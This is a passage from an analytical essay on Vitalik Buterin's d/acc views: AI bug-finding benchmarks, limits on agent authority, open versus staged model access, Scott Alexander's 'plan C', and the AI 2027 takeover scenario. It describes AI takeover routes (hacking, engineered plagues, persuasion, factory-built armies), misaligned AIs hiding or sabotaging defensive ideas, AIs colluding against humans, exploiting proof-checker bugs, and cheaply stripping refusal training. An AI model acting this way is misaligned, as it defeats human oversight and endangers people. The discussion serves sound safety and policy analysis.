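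Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of the harder half, finding the faulty function. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave whole files to three frontier models and two open ones and let each try eight times. None reliably found either the FreeBSD flaw or the OpenBSD one. When the models saw only the faulty function, all three frontier models identified the FreeBSD flaw on every try, and the better open model did so on seven of eight. Semgrep also got better results when it used conventional software to pick out suspicious places for a model to check.

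Giving the models tools and letting them work in several steps may also help. Vidoc Security, another vendor, set up two publicly available frontier models as agents and found that both could reproduce the FreeBSD result, at less than $30 per file. One also reproduced the OpenBSD result, but neither fully reproduced the findings in two other programs. A small model can therefore be enough once an expert, a conventional scanner or a stronger model has narrowed the search.

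A larger Semgrep benchmark looked at a single kind of flaw, in which a website lets users see records that aren't theirs, for example by changing the account number in a web address. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) gives results from August, including these:

| Model | Weights | Share of reports that were right | Share of known flaws found | Cost per run |
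|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 76.5% | 21.8% | $8.62 |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| Claude Mythos | Closed | 80.0% | 13.9% | Not available |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

Mythos's low ranking is weak evidence about the model itself, because Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored its answers by a different method. Results depended heavily on the surrounding software, which chooses what code a model sees and which tools it can use. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best setup as in its worst. Semgrep sells such software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the finding is still encouraging for defenders who can't afford the best model.

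Running a cheap model several times might also make up for its weakness. Five runs of GLM 5.2 cost about as much as one run of Claude Opus 5. Those five runs would find 58% of the flaws if each found an independent random 16%, but only 16% if every run found the same ones. The April tests give some reason for pessimism, because Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs, even when Semgrep gave it the right function.

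Frontier models seem to have a larger advantage on longer tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the open-weight model GLM 5.2 with older closed models. On short tasks, GLM 5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. These tests are indirect evidence about defense because they measure attacking, and AISI had few long simulations. Still, they suggest that a defender has more reason to pay for a frontier model when an agent must work through a whole codebase than when the task is a second opinion on a single function.

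### A personal assistant on a laptop

Buterin (2026) describes a similar comparison in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*. He ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on a high-end laptop. It wrote a flashcard app and a working game of Snake at the first attempt. It kept failing at an obscure piece of cryptographic code, which Claude then got right on the first try. Qwen3.5 also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometers; the correct answer was 2,768.

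He concluded that laptop models already handle "bounded" tasks such as transcription, translation and summaries well, but aren't strong enough to improve a program on their own. He would like a local model to manage the user's affairs and, when necessary, consult a stronger remote one after removing private details from the question. This is a sensible compromise, but the local model has to detect when a task is too hard for it, and a model that is confident about a 312.5-kilometer walk may fail to do that.

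A personal assistant is broad by nature but doesn't always need a frontier model. It needs human direction because its mistakes are hard to see. A user can check a translation by asking someone who speaks the language, but can't easily notice that an assistant left an important message out of a summary.

### Tools rather than agents

Buterin's essays oppose autonomous AI but don't ask developers to avoid general models, and he has held roughly this position since 2023. In his 2042 scenario, one assistant plans routes and recommends restaurants and events, and others check cryptographic proofs.

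In that year's essay, Buterin used drawing software as an example. With most image generators, a person types a request and the AI does everything else. He preferred something closer to Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. The Open Agency Architecture applies a similar idea to planning. It splits an AI system into components that interpret information, make plans and carry them out, with feedback from a variety of people between them. In an outbreak, for instance, one component might estimate how the virus is spreading and another might propose three responses. Health officials would choose one before a third component ordered any supplies.

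Buterin argued that having people give feedback at each step could also make AI safer. They would have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI would have less opportunity to pursue something nobody wanted.

Buterin did not expect such tools to be enough forever. He thought someone would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that no group of humans using handheld tools could compete with it. His answer was to connect people and machines more closely. Brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer, might cut the delay in each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps could include biological improvements to the brain and, eventually, copying minds onto computers. He admitted that this gets weird and that a device able to read and write to people's minds is dangerous, so he wants security-minded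 open-source developers to lead the work.

In 2025 Buterin added intermediate steps, such as virtual reality and sensors that read electrical signals in the muscles. He contrasted "mecha suits for the human mind", which amplify what the wearer is trying to do, with self-sustaining forms of artificial life. Akolkar reports in *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead* that in August of that year Buterin criticized the industry's enthusiasm for agents and said that more opportunities for human input make AI safer and better at its work.

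Buterin's wording became sharper in February 2026, when he objected to the phrase "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) because it doesn't specify a direction. He thought it suggested a race to build something that someone else would build two months later anyway. Later that month, a developer who goes by Sigil announced an agent meant to earn its own money, improve itself and copy itself. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes Buterin's reply that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs is bad for the world. He wrote that for now it produces slop instead of useful work. Once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, he expects it to increase the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humans.

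### Does the line hold?

Feedback distance is, roughly, how much an AI does between one human correction and the next. It depends on both how long the AI works alone and what it is able to do in that time, and one can be large while the other is small. An agent might search for a proof for a week without human feedback, but if it can't get out of its sandbox, the worst likely result is that it finds nothing. By contrast, an agent with the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can empty the wallet in a second.

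The breadth of an AI system's abilities matters as well as its autonomy. An email spam filter sorts millions of messages without supervision, which is acceptable because it can only sort mail. Sigil's agent is more worrying because it would act unsupervised with general abilities and its own money.

In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) says he wants AI to be a bicycle for the mind, not a car in which the passenger falls asleep. He also gives more precise advice on using agents safely by limiting their authority and deciding when they need confirmation from a person or an independent model.

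Buterin applies this to his own setup, which includes an agent that can read his email and messages and write to him, but needs his approval to send anything to other people. For cryptocurrency, he suggests letting an agent spend up to $100 a day without approval. This limits losses but doesn't prevent them, since a scammer who controlled the agent could still take $36,500 in a year if the owner never checked. Riskier payments would need approval from both the human and the model, on the theory that they make different mistakes. When Buterin tested his agent with a scam email, the model refused to send it the first time and warned him the second time.

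These limits are a better dividing line than autonomy. They allow a proof-writing agent to run all night while stopping a much simpler program from sending money to a stranger. Their weak point is human approval, because a short feedback distance protects people only if they think before approving. People can be tricked, as Bybit's staff were, and someone who gets 200 confirmation requests a day will probably stop reading them.

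### Speed and the shortage of reviewers

Software defenders are already short of time for thoughtful review. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, and the projects had adopted 97 fixes. Five months into Project Glasswing, VulnCheck counted 202 fixes and reported that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to assess and report flaws and to design and deploy patches.

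Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the same problem for maintainers who receive vulnerability reports. AI-written reports have improved a lot since curl ended its bug bounty, but they now take longer to handle because a plausible report deserves a serious look. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each one takes hours to days to assess. Fixing a confirmed vulnerability is usually quick.

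Attackers don't have to wait for a reviewer. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Developers traditionally keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, which gives less protection if an agent can work out the flaw from those clues. Disclosures are also increasing, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025.

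These figures are a serious argument for letting general agents do the whole job, from finding a flaw to installing the repair. A narrow tool can't do this because the job requires reading unfamiliar code, understanding how people use it, writing a patch and noticing what the patch breaks. Buterin anticipated the underlying argument in 2023, when he wrote that civilizations in which humans take a back seat would outperform those that insist on human control. He was warning about superintelligence, but the argument applies equally to a company that takes three weeks to approve a patch.

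The reviewers do catch real mistakes, however. Of 27 flaws with official identifiers, Mythos Preview had rated eight critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by maintainers. In one case, the model described an attacker taking control of workflows in Temporal Server, which companies use to run long automated processes. The maintainers rated the problem low severity because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model reading source code can easily miss such facts about how people run the software.

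An agent that fixed everything at once would still have to know how people use the software to avoid breaking it, and a bad patch that nobody reviewed could spread as widely as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Both problems would remain even if, as an advocate of full automation could argue, severity ratings matter only because people don't have time to fix everything at once.

A better reply to the case for full automation is that people can keep making the decisions while AI does much more of the preparation. Suppose a project gets ten reports a week, each takes six hours to assess, and two volunteers can each spare ten hours a week. They need 60 hours and have 20, so the backlog grows by almost seven reports a week. If each report came with an input that triggers the flaw, a tested patch and a search for duplicates, an assessment might take two hours, and the volunteers would just keep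 up. Stenberg says the reports he gets rarely contain fixes and often duplicate one another, so much of this preparation is not yet being done.

A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Maintainers had about 16 reports per project to consider, instead of hundreds.

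Preparation won't always be enough. If the same project started getting 50 reports a week, the volunteers would fall behind again, and an intruder in a network can do a lot of harm in the time it takes to wake an engineer. In those cases, it would make sense to let agents take steps that people can easily undo. An agent could disconnect a suspicious laptop for ten minutes without asking, but would need approval to delete its files. This follows the same principle as the $100 limit and gives defenders much of the speed of an autonomous agent.

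Brain-computer interfaces, Buterin's long-term answer to the speed problem, wouldn't help much with this backlog. If a maintainer spends six hours understanding a report and ten minutes typing instructions to an AI, instant typing would save less than 3% of the total time. A faster connection is more useful to an artist adjusting a picture, who can see at once what is wrong with it. To speed up a security review, the interface would have to help the maintainer understand the code faster, which is much harder than transmitting a decision the maintainer has already made.

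## Who should have access to the strongest defensive AI?

A few companies have built the strongest AI for finding and fixing software flaws, and they decide who may use it. Anthropic, for example, picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. d/acc aims for protection that doesn't depend on a trusted central authority, so its supporters have to choose between going without the best tools for a while and accepting a gatekeeper. Buterin leans toward wide access, but his opponents include people who share most of his fears about AI.

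### What the 2023 polls asked

Buterin's evidence that people reject gatekeepers is nine polls in which most respondents preferred a ten-year wait to a monopoly. He asked about three possible monopolists (a company, a government and a multinational body) on each of three platforms. The results are not nine independent samples, because many of his followers probably use more than one platform.

In his poll, Buterin asked about a technology too dangerous to release to everyone. Respondents couldn't choose open release, so votes for delay don't show support for open weights. He also didn't ask about a short head start. Someone who objects to one company having exclusive access to advanced AI for ten years might be happy for browser makers and hospitals to get it three months before everyone else.

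Buterin thought the results explained why licensing schemes for AI had met resistance. He wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research would be more popular, perhaps with exceptions for biomedical AI, combined with a requirement that developers open-source whatever remained legal. This would reduce the profit motive and widen access. Taken literally, though, the proposal would force developers to publish powerful biomedical models, in a field where attackers may already have the advantage.

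### Would competing AIs keep one another in check?

Many people who distrust a single guardian want lots of companies to build their own AIs, so that none can dominate. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI" and worries that the balance wouldn't last.

Buterin's doubt comes from Ethereum, where operators can choose among several programs to run the network. If one program controls more than two-thirds of the network, a bug in it can make the network accept a false record as final. The community therefore pressed operators to switch, and the share running Prysm, the most popular program, fell from above 70% to under 45%. He counts this as a partial success, but it took deliberate effort, and he points out that many ordinary markets have turned into natural monopolies. AI will probably be harder to balance, because an Ethereum operator can switch programs in an afternoon, while a new frontier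 lab needs billions of dollars' worth of chips.

AI systems can also help build their successors, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one lab's AI scores 20 on some scale of research ability and a rival's scores 10. If both improve by the same percentage every month, the leader stays twice as capable. But if each AI's monthly improvement, in percent, equals its current score, then after five months the leader reaches 82 and the rival 18, making the leader more than four times as capable.

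Nobody knows whether AI research works like this. Labs hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and sometimes train on one another's outputs, which narrows the gaps between them. But if Buterin is right that balance needs constant effort, publishing model weights won't by itself maintain it, and he needs to say who will make that effort.

### Alexander's plan C

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that careful AI companies should, in some circumstances, try to stay ahead. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes the opposite strategy, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under SURA, as he defines it, companies that take AI risk seriously must stop even if their rivals continue, and their employees should quit, including those who work on safety. SURA also calls for countries that take the risk seriously to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries keep racing.

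Alexander's first choice is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, which he calls plan A. Plan C is for a world that fails to get one. It depends on alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match human values, and it goes like this:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
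3. They spend the pause on alignment research, with help from AIs that are on the brink of superintelligence.
4. Just before the racing companies catch up, they release an AI that they hope is aligned.

The pause can last only as long as the lead, so one company that is six months ahead can pause for longer than two companies with a joint lead of two months. Alexander admits that this plan is dangerous, but he finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can arrange a global pause in time. He thinks SURA would waste the chance to pause, because if the careful companies stop and their safety researchers quit, a less careful company will reach the danger point first and may not pause at all.

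### Buterin's reply

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin claims only medium confidence and takes his main argument from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander once called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for anybody. Buterin considers plan C symmetric, like violence, because any lab can convince itself that it is the good one and speed up, and a nationalist who just wants America to dominate can do almost exactly the same thing for different reasons.

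d/acc relies on a similar distinction, but open weights fail its test, since a general model that anyone can download works as well for attackers as for defenders. Buterin therefore needs a separate argument for open weights. The most natural one is his golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A world where every lab publishes may be better than one where every lab hoards, but that depends on what the models can do.

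Buterin also doubts plan C's practical assumptions. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he questions whether anyone can align a powerful AI, whether developers can separate its capabilities from its safety properties, and whether the leading lab can keep control under pressure. If several labs adopt the plan, each may treat a rival's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, and they would then race against one another while all claiming to protect the public. To preserve a lead, labs would also have reason to be more secretive and to trust fewer and fewer people.

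Most of the world would have no say in these decisions. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports Buterin's complaint that plans to share AI wealth would mainly benefit citizens of the company's home country and give everyone else no legally binding claim.

Buterin's best objection to plan C is the danger of a race among the careful companies, because the plan needs them to trust one another exactly when they would gain most from breaking the agreement. Alexander has since accepted that they might fail to agree. But Buterin's alternative has to work under the same pressure. He wants to spread defensive AI tools widely enough that no organization has a decisive advantage, and to support this with open weights, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. For employees who think their work is too dangerous, he presents SURA as one option,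 along with moving to work that is entirely for social benefit or leaving the field with dignity.

Alexander's complaint that SURA has no plan for a continuing race doesn't fully apply to Buterin, who would use the time to make everyone harder to attack.

### When is it right to back the better side?

Alexander replied that he also prefers cooperation, but that the better side doesn't have to surrender when negotiations fail. Pace (2026) quotes several of his comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. People can hate war without asking Ukrainian soldiers to desert. They can want every country to give up nuclear weapons without wanting one country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

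Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that broke up the cartels' plot would presumably not reward the citizens for theirs. In another, more than 100 nuclear explosions would cause human extinction, and a country races to build enough weapons to threaten extinction before a worse country can.

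A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger humanity, but the weapon in Pace's examples endangers everyone no matter who holds it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much safer a careful company's superintelligence would be than a reckless company's.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90% with a global pause, 40% if a careful company builds superintelligence first, and 10% if a reckless one does. If the careful company keeps going and there is a 10% chance of a global pause, the overall chance of a good outcome is

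0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 45%

If the careful company stops and there is no global pause, the reckless one wins, so stopping would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to about 44% to do as well as continuing. But if the careful company's AI has only a 15% chance of turning out well, raising the chance of a pause to about 16% would be enough. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless under race conditions should therefore favor stopping, even if stopping is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

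In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope therefore lies in plan C. He considers this Alexander's strongest point but thinks Alexander overstates the conflict between the plans. He expects reasonable forms of SURA would help even plan C, although he isn't sure.

A company could also stop on a trial basis. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier lab announce a halt to its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody follows. The lab could define the pause around its own teams, which is easier than getting several companies to agree on a definition. A lab with a six-month lead that waited two months would still have four months for plan C. This seems better than quitting the race permanently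 or racing without a pause. But a lab under commercial pressure could easily declare the trial a failure after a week.

### Splitting a model between countries

Buterin also proposes a "transparent sandbox" to reduce the power of whoever builds the strongest model. EconoTimes reports that it would physically split the model's weights across jurisdictions, making it hard for any one organization to control them all.

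A language model processes text through a series of layers, so one way to do this would be to give each of four countries a quarter of the layers. The first country would process the text and send its results to the second, and so on. No country could run the model alone, and any of them could stop it.

This would be slow, because a model normally writes one token at a time and each token has to pass through every layer. Light in optical fiber takes about a tenth of a second to go around a 20,000-kilometer ring, so the model could write at most about ten tokens a second for each job. An agent that needed a million tokens would take more than a day, although the system could run many jobs at once. The speed limit might be an advantage if the model is dangerous.

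Giving each country a veto also makes the system fragile. A political quarrel or a cut cable could shut it down in the middle of a cyberattack. If each quarter of the model were stored in two countries, the system could survive losing any one country. But two countries might then be able to run the whole model without the others, if one held quarters one and two and the other held quarters three and four.

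Whoever trains the model may have a full copy before the four countries split the weights, so the countries would also have to divide the training or watch someone delete the original. Splitting the weights controls how people use the model, but it doesn't give a maintainer in a fifth country access, so the four countries would still have to decide whom to serve.

### The case for letting defenders go first

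People can oppose open release without trusting AI companies very much. Their best argument for staged access, in which vetted defenders get a model before the public, is that the order of access matters. In the earlier example with 100 software flaws, the number open to attack rises to 25 if both sides get better tools at the same time, as they would under an open release, but never exceeds nine if defenders get them first.

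The cryptographic discoveries disclosed in December 2026 illustrate the case for restricting access. Mowshowitz notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. He adds that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. If a freely available model had found these weaknesses first, criminals might have learned of them before anyone issued a warning. Restricting access means the public has to trust the companies about the details, but that is better than learning of the weaknesses through an attack.

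Open release is also irreversible. A company can suspend a suspicious account, add a filter or withdraw a model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this, because people with the weights can remove that training. In 2023 researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer who waits can still publish later, so uncertainty about a model's dangers is a reason to wait. Buterin can answer that concentrated power may be irreversible too, which is a serious objection to a ten-year monopoly but a much weaker one to a delay of a few months.

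Small malicious groups are the hardest problem for open release. Suppose one user in a million wants to start an epidemic and could do it with a strong model's help. The expected number of such people is 0.1 among 100,000 vetted users and 50 among 50 million users. The millions of well-meaning users offset those 50 only if they can build defenses quickly enough. One maintainer's software patch can protect everyone who installs it, but a vaccine for a new disease takes months at best.

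This suggests deciding on access separately for each ability. A developer could publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but leave dangerous biology out of its training data. An attacker could add some of that knowledge back, but this should take more work than undoing a model's training to refuse.

Staged access is useful only if defenders fix flaws during their head start. VulnCheck measured about 40 fixes a month for Project Glasswing. At that pace, the number of fixes made in a seven-month head start would equal roughly 1% of the suspected flaws that Mythos Preview had found by May. Many of the rest are probably minor or not real flaws. Even so, a program that gives large companies early access but makes volunteer maintainers wait will waste much of its head start.

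### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument about open weights became more heated in July 2026 over Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Dean W. Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, called its release "decelerationist", according to *OpenAI战略主管Dean W. Ball称Kimi开源是减速主义，为何2.8万亿参数模型引发AI路线之争？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网). The label makes sense if free models take revenue that closed labs would otherwise spend on building stronger ones, even though open release lets more people use AI. Buterin suggested mandatory open source in 2023 partly to weaken the profit motive, so he might count this effect as a benefit.

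Later that month a Chinese commentary attacked closed models from the other direction. 钛媒体's *To Anthropic：闭海无边，开源是岸* compares Anthropic to a water company that won't reveal how its pipes are laid or accept outside supervision, saying someone might poison the water. It argues that an operator who alone sets the safety standards, judges the risks and decides who gets access is also a risk. The comparison is somewhat unfair because government institutes do test Anthropic's models, but they don't decide who gets early access. The commentary's objection is close to d/acc's own.

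Buterin sympathizes with open-weight labs in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and the label implies that these labs owe their success to copying. Closed labs also trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, so they aren't well placed to complain. But if open models learn a lot from closed ones, they might fall further behind once the leading labs stop releasing their best models. Plan C's pause could then last longer than today's gap suggests.

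Open models currently trail the best closed models by months, roughly four to seven in AISI's cyber tests of GLM 5.2. Kimi K3 also trailed the best closed model in Semgrep's August benchmark. These results concern cybersecurity and compare released models. Open models must be further behind the strongest systems that closed labs have not released.

Restricting open models would be difficult. An American ban on Kimi K3 would stop law-abiding hospitals from using it, but not criminals who already had a copy, and it wouldn't bind developers in other countries. Limits on new releases would need agreement between at least the United States and China.

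Open weights also give people less independence than the name suggests. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. Most users would have to rent access from a company with the right servers. They could choose among companies, so no single one could cut them off. That is a real improvement from d/acc's point of view, but it falls far short of Buterin's private assistant on a laptop.

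### Evidence that would favor each side

Several facts could shift this argument, and people can already investigate some of them:

| Question | Favors wide access | Favors staged access |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind are open models? | A few weeks, so a head start ends before defenders can use it | Long enough for defenders to install most urgent fixes |
| Who gets early access? | Mainly large companies from one country | Volunteer maintainers, small hospitals and foreign defenders too |
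| Where do attackers get help? | Closed models help them almost as much, through stolen accounts or tricks that defeat the safeguards | Serious attacks depend on open models without safeguards |
| Can developers remove dangerous abilities? | Yes, and restoring them is expensive | No, or anyone can restore them cheaply |
| Do the leading companies keep their promises? | They extend their head starts and reject outside checks | They release on schedule and pause when they said they would |

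The lag between open and closed models is the easiest to measure, since anyone can run the same test on both. Misuse is much harder to measure. A company that runs a closed model can examine what its users ask, but nobody has a record of what people do with a model on their own machines. Finding few attacks that used open models would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than finding few that used closed ones.

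## Could these defenses hold against superintelligent AI?

Wide access to good AI won't save anyone if the resulting defenses can't stop the AI that people fear most. In January 2025 Buterin named three ways an AI might take over the world and matched each with a kind of defense:

- It hacks people's computers, so they need cyber defense.
- It creates a super-plague, so they need biological defense.
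- It persuades people to trust it, or to distrust one another, so they need information defense.

Buterin needs these defenses to last because he considers legal liability and limits on computing power temporary. If a supercomputer can do something today, he expects a laptop to be able to do it about five years later. A delay only helps if people use the time to build more durable defenses.

### Is the list complete?

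The list leaves out physical force. An AI that already runs factories could build its own army. Buterin could reply that an AI would first have to hack an army's machines or persuade someone to hand them over, but that is true only of armies that already exist.

The defenses against the third route also cover only part of it. Community Notes, scam warnings and personal filters all look for a suspicious claim or message. An AI could earn people's trust by doing excellent work for several years. Every message it sent might be true and useful, so a filter would find nothing to flag, and officials would hand over more and more authority for what looked like good reasons.

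### How AI 2027 ends

Buterin defended the scheme in detail in July 2025, in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Scott Alexander and others. In the worse of its two endings, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, races against China and wrongly believes its AI is aligned. An AI named Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world and covers much of the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

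In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with his own comments, and other researchers added theirs. Buterin doesn't appear among the commenters in the first three months, so his answers to them have to come from the essay or his later writing.

### Buterin's case against a clean victory

Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He didn't dispute that superintelligence might be dangerous.

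He began with biology. He guessed that better air could cut the spread of disease fourfold, that people who learned immediately of their infection could cut it threefold by staying home, and that even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He estimated that the measures together would cut transmission 10- to 20-fold, allowing for uncertainty, and thought this would stop even measles. In a population with no immunity, one measles case leads to roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to between 0.67 and 1, but a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing. His fourfold figure for air is also far larger than the reductions measured in trials. Replacing it with the 12% reduction from the South Australian care homes lowers the total to about fivefold. That would still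 stop a virus with a reproduction number of 3, if the other two guesses are right.

Buterin also doubted that a disease could spread around the world undetected if many places were continuously sequencing samples. CASPER, the American sewage monitoring network, covers areas with 13 million people, so this would require an enormous expansion. He also imagined defenses that are still science fiction, such as filters inside the nose and lungs and a wearable device that makes and injects treatments as new infections appear. He admitted that these measures don't address everything in the scenario, including insect-sized drones, and that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous even with them.

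But he thought defenders could deter an AI even if they couldn't defeat it. An AI that already has a powerful position might not risk it on an attack that could partly fail. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and its present position at 80. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of success is above 80%. If it expects people to discover its real goals and shut it down, its present position might be worth only 20, and any chance above 20% would be enough. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that considers its position secure, and such an AI may already have most of what it wants.

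Next, Buterin considered an AI that combines biological attack with other methods. Defenses against a plague would then depend on three conditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack every country's defenses and switch them off at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

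He thought the first could go either way. Governments might all buy their security systems from one contractor, or they might choose local and open-source technology. He expected most pessimists to consider the other two hopeless, so he argued for each.

For cybersecurity, he pointed to falling rates of bugs per thousand lines of code, better sandboxes, and AI that could find or rule out flaws before anyone releases a program. The bug rates came from a survey he had an AI system compile, so they are weak evidence. His better argument starts from the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, which think at 2,400 times human speed and so could do as much thinking as 240 billion people. Either they can write secure code for the few systems that keep people alive, in which case secure code is possible, or they can't, and superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario supposes.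 This is a persuasive argument that secure code is possible, but in the scenario all those copies work for the attacker.

To defend against persuasion, he wanted people to get information from many separate places and to have a personal AI analyzer only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. A Taiwanese app that checks links and rumors on the user's phone is an early example. He conceded that most people wouldn't have such an analyzer within the scenario's timeline, but thought it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs.

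Buterin concluded that policy can change how easily a leading AI could eliminate everyone else. He still supported alignment research, transparency rules for AI companies and slowing superintelligence down. But he thought the scenario's logic encouraged people to build one dominant AI and hope it was good, which would remove the means of resisting it if it wasn't. He wanted technology to spread enough to keep a balance of power, and he favored defenses that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") over ones that hunt down attackers.

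### Whose AI builds the defenses?

Kokotajlo's most damaging reply was that the defenders may have no AI they can trust. In his scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain wrongly believes it has, and its Chinese rival has taken the same shortcuts. A politician who asks a second AI whether the first is lying would be asking another misaligned AI. The only AIs able to invent Buterin's wearable device would belong to OpenBrain or its rival, and those AIs would sabotage the device if it got in their way.

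Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, added that having many companies might not help, because they would train their AIs by similar methods on similar data. Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario's forecasts, thought that being able to tell whether an AI was aligned mattered more than being able to build an aligned one in 2028. For example, a trustworthy AI analyzer would be of little use to a president who couldn't tell that it was trustworthy.

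Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, doubted that an AI could withhold defenses without giving itself away. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas for defensive technology and ask human experts for 50 of their own. A great idea that only the humans had would be suspicious. Suppose the AI hides five good ideas and the experts have a 20% chance of thinking of each one. The chance that they think of at least one is

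1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

But an honest AI that simply overlooked five ideas would produce the same result. Kokotajlo made a similar point about OpenAI. He said most people don't want the company to gather unaccountable power, and it isn't doing everything outside experts might recommend to prevent this, but people can't agree on whether that shortfall is sinister or ordinary. Lukas Finnveden, another AI safety researcher, replied that a whole company confronting its own AI has much more power than a few critics confronting OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed for a company whose staff all distrust the AI and want the defenses, but his scenario is about a company whose leaders trust the AI.

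There might also be several misaligned AIs. Finnveden expected them to cooperate against humanity and divide what they won. Davidson asked why none of them would make a deal with humans instead and expose the others. Humans have courts and contracts to back their promises, and an AI that would be satisfied with modest wealth might accept a small payment. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought people could never enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden liked the idea of offering deals but thought humans probably wouldn't offer enough to satisfy an AI that wanted a large share of all future resources.

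Buterin's essay answers this only in part. Local, open models make secret tampering harder and give people more than one AI to choose from, but they don't make any of those AIs aligned. According to EconoTimes, Buterin later objected to Alexander's plan C partly because nobody can be sure that advanced systems can be aligned. If that doubt counts against a careful company's superintelligence, it also counts against the nearly superintelligent analyzer that is supposed to protect people from it.

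Machine-checked proofs avoid the problem because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. Ruthenis warned that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the proof checker or write a statement that people misunderstand. Both are real dangers, but several teams can examine a short checker and a short list of statements, which isn't possible with an AI's political advice. The trust objection is therefore much stronger against Buterin's information defense than against his cyber defense.

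### Would anyone install the defenses in time?

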